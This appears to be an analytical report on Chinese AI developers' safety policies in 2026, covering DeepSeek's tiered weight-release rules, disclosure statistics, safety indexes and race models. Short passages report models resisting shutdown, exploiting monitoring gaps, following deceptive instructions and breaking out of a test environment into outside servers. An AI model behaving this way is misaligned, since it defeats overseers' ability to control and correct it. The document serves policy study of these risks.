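DeepSeek also described how it reduces risk, and *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) summarises the measures. The company checks and filters training data, trains models to behave safely and adds filters to its service. For open weights, it also relies on licences and acceptable-use terms. However, it releases its weights mainly under the MIT License, which puts no limits on how people use a model. Even a stricter licence would do little to stop criminals, though it might deter companies.

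### The ethics committee

An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees the policy. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 reports that the committee can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to release the weights of any model in the policy's two higher tiers.

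Some of its members therefore come from the teams that build and sell the models. DeepSeek has also promised to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. This should help if the company does it properly, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

The seven-member minimum for DeepSeek's committee suggests a domestic influence, since China's 2023 trial rules on the ethics review of science and technology set the same minimum. But those rules also call for some members from outside the organisation, and press accounts of DeepSeek's committee list only internal teams.

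### The four risks and the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with EU law. It names four "systemic risks" that signatories must assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's list is the same but omits radiological and nuclear risks.

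The policy's wording is even closer to the EU code's. 赵 reports that DeepSeek defines loss of control as a state in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition then lists the same seven items as the EU code, in the same order: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI. The extract in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) shows that the policy's opening passage adopts the EU's term, "systemic risk", while noting that these dangers are also commonly called "frontier risk".

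The seven items are unlikely to match by chance. But the press accounts do not report DeepSeek crediting the code, so any influence is an inference, and it may have been indirect. The policy refers to the red lines in the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews, and that framework covers the same four areas. Concordia AI also knows the European rules. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators.

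DeepSeek would have a practical reason to follow the code. EU law places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk, even if the models are open-weight. But using the same categories does not make a company compliant. The code generally expects independent outside evaluators to test such models, with some exceptions. It also expects measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, whereas DeepSeek bases its tiers on how a model compares with other companies' models.

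### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference groups, open-weight models and leading closed models available through APIs. It assigns the model a tier in each of four risk areas but no overall tier.

| Tier | Level in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
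| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, applies its safeguards strictly, tests without service-level safeguards and considers a staged release. The ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin. The ethics committee approves |

A red-line analysis examines how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek also prioritises safeguards that still work after the weights are public, which favours changes to the model over filters on a server.

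A new model's tier in a risk area depends on its own level, *c*, the level of the strongest open-weight model, *o*, and the frontier level, *f*. DeepSeek controls only *c*. The model is L1 if *c* < *o*, L2 if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*, and L3 if *c* ≥ *f*.

Accounts differ on what the levels measure. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes a comparison of capabilities, while 程 describes L1 as having a lower *risk* than the strongest open-weight model. If only capabilities count, V4 Pro 0813 would have been L1 in every area, despite the 40 per cent shutdown result, because it was less capable than the best open-weight models in all of them. If tendencies count as well, it might have been L2 for manipulation, because it was more willing than other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics.

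### A model with one dangerous skill

In a hypothetical example, DeepSeek scores a new model called Cormorant out of 100 in each area, though its real policy has no such scale.

| Risk area | Cormorant | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 41 | 55 | 68 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 38 | 47 | 52 | L1 |
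| Loss of control | 22 | 30 | 33 | L1 |

Cormorant averages about 46, below the 51 for the open-weight references, so an overall ranking would make it look unremarkable. But TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek judges each area separately, so the hacking score is enough to trigger the strictest conditions.

DeepSeek could still offer Cormorant through its website if the model passes the separate assessment for that service. Before releasing the weights, it would have to test Cormorant without filters and compare the result with a red line. The red line might be the ability to attack a well-defended power company without human help. If Cormorant falls well short of this, DeepSeek can record the safety margin, ask the committee for approval and publish the weights.

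If the safety margin is too small, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Suppose DeepSeek retrains Cormorant without data on attacks and the score drops from 82 to 74. (Moonshot's restrictions lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's own hacking test by a similar amount.) Cormorant would then be L2, so DeepSeek would no longer have to show a safety margin, but it would still have to analyse the red line and get the committee's approval.

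### How rivals can change a model's tier

DeepSeek could also leave Cormorant alone, keep the weights private and wait.

| Event | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Cormorant | Cormorant's cyber tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes Cormorant | 70 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| An American company launches a stronger closed model | 70 | 90 | 82 | L2 |
| Another Chinese developer publishes stronger weights | 85 | 90 | 82 | L1 |

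Cormorant's hacking ability has not changed, yet DeepSeek could now publish it after an ordinary assessment, with no red-line analysis or committee vote. If hacking ability spread as fast as general ability does on Raschka's index, a frontier model would fall to L1 in roughly three months.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on 13 August. The next day, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which was soon the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The later assessment compared V4 Pro with both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so the overall ranking does not show whether V4 Pro was already behind the best open-weight model at release.

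#### The case for relative tiers

The argument for this design is that only the risk a release adds should count. If criminals can already download a model that scores 85, they gain little from one that scores 82. Withholding the weaker model would do almost nothing to stop them, and hospitals and researchers would lose a useful tool. DeepSeek also says it wants to preserve the benefits of open weights, which let defenders run models on their own systems and build new safety tools.

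This argument works best for the line between L1 and L2, which depends on what people can already download. Even there, it may not hold if the new model runs on cheaper hardware, is easier to jailbreak, or is unusually good at one kind of attack in a way that isn't visible in its average score.

The argument is much weaker for the line between L2 and L3. When an American company launches a stronger closed model, criminals do not get a copy without safeguards. Publishing Cormorant would add as much risk after the launch as before it, but its tier would still drop. DeepSeek could reply that a model beyond the frontier is unfamiliar, and that the world learns to cope once others have released something similar. That might justify some relaxation, but only if defenders do catch up.

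#### The case against

The main objection is that the thresholds can rise together, with the least cautious developer setting the standard for everyone else. If every developer measures itself against the others, all of them can follow their own rules while the most dangerous public model keeps getting more dangerous. DeepSeek's policy requires an L2 or L3 review before it releases a model more dangerous than any already public. But a company with no such policy can release one without a review, and DeepSeek can then follow at L1.

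DeepSeek seems to have recognized part of this problem. 程 reports that the company records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each release to a risk, along with the risk's severity, likelihood and uncertainty. A cumulative estimate could show that many small increases in risk had added up to a large one. The red lines are also more stable than the tiers, since they describe outcomes rather than rivals' scores. However, the reported conditions require a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so a model that falls to L1 does not need one. Requiring the analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability would close this gap.

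#### Similar clauses in American frameworks

American companies have used the same reasoning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

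The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. It said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is the closest comparison, because Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time. Its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model would presumably not meet that test if existing models already enabled the same scenario, so a competitor's release could change whether a Meta model met it.

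The EU code also has a relative rule, but for a narrower purpose. It exempts a model from the code's security requirements if a more capable model has public weights. This makes sense because thieves have little reason to steal a model when they can download a better one.

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds in advance, and their clauses treated a competitor's release as a reason for an exception that they would have to justify publicly. DeepSeek's tiers change without any such decision, so a model can drop from L3 to L1 even if nobody at DeepSeek argues that it has become acceptable to release. The public may never learn that the model was once L3.

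### What is still missing

DeepSeek has promised to include in every model card a statement that it evaluated the model under the policy, a summary of the results (including any from outside evaluators), and the reasons for the release decision. R1's model card had none of this. But DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins for the most capable models, according to ChinaTechNews.

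The policy also relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Some judgement is unavoidable because two models rarely rank the same way on every hacking test, so the choice of benchmarks could decide the tier. But without published tests or margins, a reader can't tell whether a model that DeepSeek called L1 was clearly behind the best open-weight model or nearly level with it. Closed reference models may also refuse some of the tests, which would make the frontier look lower and put DeepSeek's models in a higher tier. That error would be on the side of caution.

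None of the press accounts mention a duty to get an outside audit before release. The November assessment shows that DeepSeek is willing to pay for independent tests and accept unwelcome results, but it came too late to affect the decision on V4 Pro's weights. DeepSeek could commission the next one earlier, perhaps while the model is available only through its API.

Enforcement is also up to DeepSeek. No Chinese law requires this policy, and the AI Industry Alliance commitments DeepSeek signed in 2024 do not oblige it to withhold a dangerous model. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

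The press accounts also don't mention any model that DeepSeek has classified, delayed or changed under the policy. Its next open-weight release should provide the first evidence, because the model card is supposed to explain the decision. A routine L1 release would reveal little about how the committee will handle the harder decision of whether to publish a model that beats every open-weight rival at something dangerous.

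## How the developers compare on published safety tests

Before the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers rarely published safety results for the models they released. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 releases and found a result for the specific model in only 31. Nine of those results were available by launch day. Indexes that mainly reward disclosure also place Chinese companies well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The gap is less consistent when graders assess how models behave, with Alibaba and Z.ai scoring higher than Meta and xAI. Chinese companies have also run unpublished safety tests, but there is little evidence that these included thorough tests for dangerous capabilities.

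### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis counted the models with published safety test results among those released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, the search company Baidu and the start-up StepFun. Reuters reported the count in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises it.

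| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| A safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A result published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |

Of the 44 releases with any safety disclosure, 31 had results. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian security site SecurityLab, is the source for the 16 late results and counts them in addition to the 31. That can't be right, because it would make 47 releases with results, more than the 44 with any disclosure. The 16 are almost certainly part of the 31, and the remaining six may be results without a clear date.

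This comparison includes only results that concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities and that apply to a particular version of a model. It excludes general promises to test and DeepSeek's 2025 document on how it trains its models.

Most of the nine results available at launch were also limited in scope. According to SecurityLab, four covered behavioural safety and three covered abilities relevant to cyberattacks or biological risks. At most three of the 857 releases therefore launched with a published dangerous-capability result. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper dangerous-capability assessment.

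Half of the late results appeared more than 42 days after release, and the longest delay was 349 days. DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 in *Nature* appeared 240 days after the model's release.

SecurityLab considers reasoning models the most obvious gap, because 93 per cent of reasoning model releases had no published safety test results. The share was slightly higher for all releases, so this is not evidence that developers disclosed less about reasoning models than about others. It is still worrying because reasoning models tend to be more capable.

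The count ended just before several of the most informative disclosures. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores in October, and MiniMax described M4's dangerous abilities in December. Including both would raise the number of releases with results at launch from nine to eleven but would hardly change the percentage.

### Small models and flagships

The figure of 3.6 per cent counts a tiny model the same as a flagship. Most of the 857 releases must be smaller, older or specialised models, or new versions of existing ones, because nine companies could not have produced that many flagships in less than six years. Each company would have had to release a new one about every three weeks.

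How SemiAnalysis counted models matters because developers often release them in families. DeepSeek published eight models on the day it launched R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family also had eight. If a developer tested only the largest of eight models and SemiAnalysis counted each size separately, its disclosure rate would be 12.5 per cent, even though it had tested the model that mattered most. If the family counted as one release, the rate would be 100 per cent. The press accounts do not give the rule SemiAnalysis used for different sizes, but it required a result for each specific version, which suggests that one test would not cover a whole family.

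Counting this way is reasonable for some purposes, because a small model can be easier to jailbreak than a large one from the same family, and far more people can run it at home. But a 1-billion-parameter model that translates menus doesn't need a test for biological weapons risk, so its developer isn't at fault for omitting one.

The published totals don't separate flagships from other models, so the rate for flagships can only be estimated roughly. Suppose each of the nine companies released two flagships a year from the start of 2023, for a total of about 67 by mid-September 2026. If all nine results published by launch were for flagships, 13 per cent of flagships would have had a result by launch. If all 31 results were for flagships, 46 per cent would have had a result published at any time. Both assumptions about the results favour the companies, yet most flagships would still have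 launched without a published result.

R1 and Qwen3 launched without safety results, and CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no agent security results for GLM-5.2. All three were major models from leading developers, so the low rate is not just due to counting small models.

The count also leaves out American companies. Google and Meta publish many small models too, and SemiAnalysis might have found low rates if it had examined them the same way. Showing that Chinese companies disclose less requires a measure that covers both countries.

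### Grades for disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the grades in four of the six areas. It leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last with 0.33.

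| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |

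The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant, because they cover tests that companies ran on their current flagships. Companies score higher if they test for dangerous capabilities, run trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and give outside testers access before release. All three Chinese companies failed. Their failing grades are the best available answer to the objection that SemiAnalysis counted too many small models.

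Some companies outside China also assessed risk poorly, and even the American leaders did not do especially well. No company had run trials with human users on the flagship models in the index, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were ahead because they had documented their tests and worked with outside testers. Meta was somewhat behind them. xAI was closer to the Chinese companies, and Mistral failed, as the Chinese companies did.

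Some of the indicators favour Western companies. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company reports to a G7 process, which China does not belong to, and whether it signed the European Union's code of practice. It also depends on whether the company supported a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could test its models thoroughly and still reject that statement. To reduce bias, the Future of Life Institute gave the seven experts an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of them, Yi Zeng, works at a Chinese university. The experts thought the Chinese companies' grades owed more to regulation than to any safety leadership of their own.

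The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, which let them ignore trivial ones but makes small differences hard to interpret. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless, but the gap between either company and Anthropic is much too large to explain by weighting.

Stanford's December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is a purer measure of disclosure. It scores companies out of 100 for publishing information on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the middle. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the index covered for the first time, both finished above xAI and the image company Midjourney, which each scored 14.

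A high score in Stanford's index does not necessarily mean that a developer has tested its models for safety. A developer can earn points by documenting where its data came from, even if it has never checked whether the model can write code for cyberattacks. The index is mainly useful for showing that secrecy is common in the United States as well.

### Tests of how models behave

Concordia AI tests the models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covered 15 developers worldwide at launch, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, and Concordia AI presents it as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first results, from the third quarter of 2025.

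Each model receives a risk index that reflects both its dangerous abilities and how safely it behaves, with a higher number meaning greater risk. A developer can lower its model's index by adding better safeguards, but a weak model can also have a low index because it can't do much. Publishing a long safety report doesn't change the index.

In the first edition, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at a low level of risk, while the risk indexes for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell. The fall came while these companies were publishing very little about safety. They may have improved their models' refusals without disclosing how they measured the improvement.

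The later results are less encouraging. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI reported in August that risk indexes had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the increase may come from changes to the tests. But the increase would also be consistent with the rapid growth in hacking ability that British and American government testers found in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

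Some evidence from outside Concordia AI supports its finding of stagnation on loss of control. AsiaOne reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Concordia AI also has business relationships with some of the companies it monitors. DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro 0813, and it wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. Findings from a monitor with no clients among the developers would be more convincing.

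Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a newer safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and combines four public tests with one that uses common jailbreaks. The official Chinese assessment also penalises both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, so Chinese developers already have practice balancing the two. The jailbreaks may be harder for them, since the official assessment doesn't require models to resist a determined attacker.

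### Where the rankings disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI do well in both the Future of Life Institute's grades and Concordia AI's first results. The two assessments differ mostly on the companies that score lower.

Meta received a D+ for risk assessment, while Alibaba and Z.ai both failed. Alibaba and Z.ai did better on current harms, with a C- each to Meta's D-. The current harms grade takes in scores on several public safety benchmarks, and Alibaba's were stronger than the experts had expected. The experts also praised Alibaba for being open about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. So a company that had published almost nothing about dangerous capabilities could still have a model that behaved fairly well in ordinary safety tests.

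The comparison is imperfect because the current-harms grade also covers privacy, military use and real incidents. The experts criticised Meta over harm to children, for example, which has little to do with its models' benchmark scores. The grade also covers whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which a developer can hardly prevent once it has published the model's weights.

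DeepSeek's evaluation in *Nature* reported that R1 performed poorly under jailbreaks. Publishing those results should raise DeepSeek's score on an index of disclosure, while the results themselves should lower R1's score on an index of behaviour. A company that had an equally vulnerable model but published nothing would score lower on disclosure and no lower on behaviour.

Behavioural scores are therefore more useful to someone choosing a chatbot for a school, while disclosure scores are more useful for judging whether a developer would notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model. Neither kind of index can replace a direct test of how much a model would help an attacker.

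### Tests that companies did not publish

The main objection to counting publications is that a company may test a model and keep the results private. SemiAnalysis acknowledged this possibility for the 813 releases without a disclosure. The Future of Life Institute also accepts that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer.

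Some testing certainly goes unpublished. Chinese law requires companies to assess the content safety of their public chatbots, but they don't have to publish the reports. CAICT, the government research institute, has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but ChinAI noted that most of its results are anonymous. Counting only named results would miss nearly all of this work.

A company's silence about a test is stronger evidence that it didn't run the test if companies usually publish their results. Suppose half of all companies have run a particular test. If nine in ten of those publish the result, the chance that a silent company ran the test is 9 per cent. If one in three publishes, the chance is 40 per cent. Chinese companies publish so few of their content-safety tests that silence about one is almost no evidence that they didn't run it. Nobody outside the companies knows how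 many tests they have run for dangerous capabilities.

In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its models for "frontier risks", including self-replication and cyberattacks. The newspaper's source was an anonymous person familiar with the matter, and it was unclear which models DeepSeek had tested or when.

The claim is plausible because Shanghai AI Laboratory had published its methods for testing both risks two months earlier, so DeepSeek would not have had to invent its own. DeepSeek's 2026 policy also covers cyberattacks and loss of control, and such a policy would be easier to write after some experience with the tests.

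But DeepSeek published a long safety evaluation of R1 in the same month as the newspaper's report, and it included neither kind of test. If DeepSeek had good results, the peer-reviewed article was an obvious place to publish them. DeepSeek might have left results out because they were sensitive or embarrassing, or because they concerned another model. Or it might have run only a few informal experiments not worth publishing.

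According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance requirement and not as a research priority of their own. This would encourage content-safety tests, which the rules require, much more than optional tests for cyberattacks or weapons. The latest government guidance, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, has not changed that. TC260, the national standards committee, published it in September 2026. It discusses models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from isolated environments, but it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, according to SecurityLab.

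DeepSeek has probably run some dangerous-capability tests that it never published. The anonymous claim isn't enough to show that the tests were thorough, that DeepSeek ran them before releasing a model, or that a bad result would have delayed the release. Unpublished tests also give the public little benefit, because the people defending hospitals and power companies can't prepare for a dangerous model capability they haven't heard about.

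### Practices in December 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June and SemiAnalysis in mid-September, so neither covers the many developments that autumn. Moonshot and MiniMax, which the institute did not grade, published more about their newest models' hacking abilities than Alibaba did. DeepSeek adopted a safety framework after the institute had given it a failing grade for not having one.

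On this recent evidence, the start-ups have been more open than Alibaba, the largest company in the group. The pattern depends on only a few models, and some older ones, such as R1, are exceptions. Overall disclosure rates can also mislead when comparing large and small companies. A large company that publishes results for 4 of its 100 models has a lower rate (4 per cent) than a start-up that does so for 3 of 20 (15 per cent), even though the large company may have tested every flagship. Large companies may also be catching up. AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had set up a new safety department.

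The table shows what is publicly known about the five developers as of early December 2026. "None known" does not mean a company has done nothing in private.

| Developer | Test results at launch | Dangerous-capability results | Safety framework | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None for R1. The outside assessment of V4 Pro 0813 came three months after release | Yes, from Concordia AI, for V4 Pro 0813 | Yes, since December 2026 | New rules for releasing weights, with no known use so far |
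| Alibaba | None for Qwen3. Described safety measures for Qwen4-Max without scores | None known | None known | Closed weights for Qwen4-Max, probably for commercial reasons |
| Z.ai | Some for GLM-5.3 | Limited results for GLM-5.3 | General guidance written with Concordia AI, but no company policy known | Staged release of GLM-5.3, ending with public weights |
| Moonshot | Hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, before it released the weights | Yes, with and without the restrictions | None known | Reduced hacking ability, then public weights |
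| MiniMax | Description of M4's dangerous abilities | Yes, including published attacks on cryptographic schemes | None known | Some of M4's abilities restricted and its weights delayed, according to Ma and TechNode |

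## Whether talk of a national race changed what was tested

Talk of a race between China and the United States probably had little direct effect on which safety tests Chinese developers ran. DeepSeek and Alibaba had dropped safety results from their main technical reports before that talk grew sharply in January 2025. Companies under the same national pressure later behaved very differently from one another, and several disclosed more in late 2026 as the gap with the United States narrowed. Chinese law, competition at home and the late arrival of serious hacking ability each explain part of the record better than the race talk does. The rivalry may still have affected testing indirectly, because American export controls left Chinese developers with less computing power.

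### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the idea that racing makes developers careless. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI is a safe success with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

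The teams also feel some enmity, *e*, towards each other. A safe success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to each of the others. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7, know each other's capabilities, and have an enmity of 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety level) is 0.5. The follower can beat that with any safety level below 0.2. This would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of a safe success, which is better than the zero it gets from losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.7 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The follower then gives up, because it could only tie even if it took no precautions.

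If the follower's capability is 0.9, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. The leader is as capable as before, but it can take fewer precautions because its rival is closer.

The follower has less reason to gamble when enmity is lower. Let Δ be the capability gap, *s* the leader's safety level and *e* the level of enmity. To win, the follower needs a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gives up when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

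| Capabilities | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 that everyone knows, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent for two teams with an enmity of 1, and 83 per cent for five. With an enmity of 0.5, the figures are 42 and 67 per cent, so five teams at this level are about as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1.

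The model does not require the teams to come from different countries. Five Chinese companies competing for the same customers could cut precautions for the reasons it describes, even if none of them considered the United States.

The model also applies most directly to the leading developer, because its formula determines that developer's level of safety. American companies lead on most measures, so the model's clearest prediction is that they would take fewer precautions as Chinese developers caught up. The model assumes that one team wins permanently, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months. It also assumes that every precaution slows development, although a company can run some tests while its engineers are still finishing the product.

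### Later theory and an experiment

Philosophers have made the same argument in terms of time and labour. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, used a model in which each developer has a "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely. Racing pushes capability up faster and leaves less time for safety research at each level. It also gives developers a reason to move staff and AI labour from safety to capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy. If so, companies in a race could publish less without changing what they test.

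In some newer economic models, firms don't always race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether public leaderboards and test results make a race safer.

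*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. Pairs of people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

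The experimenters registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The experimenters then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. The paper's title refers to a weaker finding, that players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

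Fernández Domingos and Han's results suggest that competition can make people less careful, but the results are not about national competition. An experiment could test its effect by telling some players that their opponent was a rival country, telling others that it was an ordinary company, and comparing their choices.

### What officials and company leaders say

Senior Chinese officials have tended to describe the race as a danger. On 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos against letting countries compete over AI without restraint. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping promoted openness and called for AI to stay safe and controllable. Kristy Loke, writing for the Asia Society, read the emphasis on openness as implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

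That November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a more strongly worded article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and could even threaten human survival. Qing blamed "individual countries" for damaging trust with repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, and for making it hard for the major powers to assess risks together. In an earlier commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan (2026) argued that the United States pays too little attention to safety because it lets the market lead. Zhong cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

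Both writers had an interest in blaming Washington, and neither described what Chinese companies test. Other Chinese writing treats the contest more like a sport. A September 2026 commentary by Zhou Li celebrated the "collective breakthrough" of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the shrinking gap with the United States. Zhou's list of achievements included GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. A safety team might have read that score as a warning. NIST had made the same mistake in reverse when it listed weak hacking skills among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

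Company founders have talked about the United States too, but their best-known remarks are about originality and chips. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and that export bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reports how industry insiders responded when Western critics questioned Chinese developers' safety practices in early 2026. They said that the companies were reducing risks in their own way and that people shouldn't judge them from a Western perspective. The insiders were defending a different idea of safety, not claiming that the race left no time for testing.

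American leaders have made the argument about time more openly. President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown would help China catch up, according to Sedensky's (2026) Associated Press report *Bessent*. In December 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to Reuters as cited by Ma. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that the last three US administrations had all regarded China as America's most important competitor in AI, according to the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

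### Has anyone described a dropped test?

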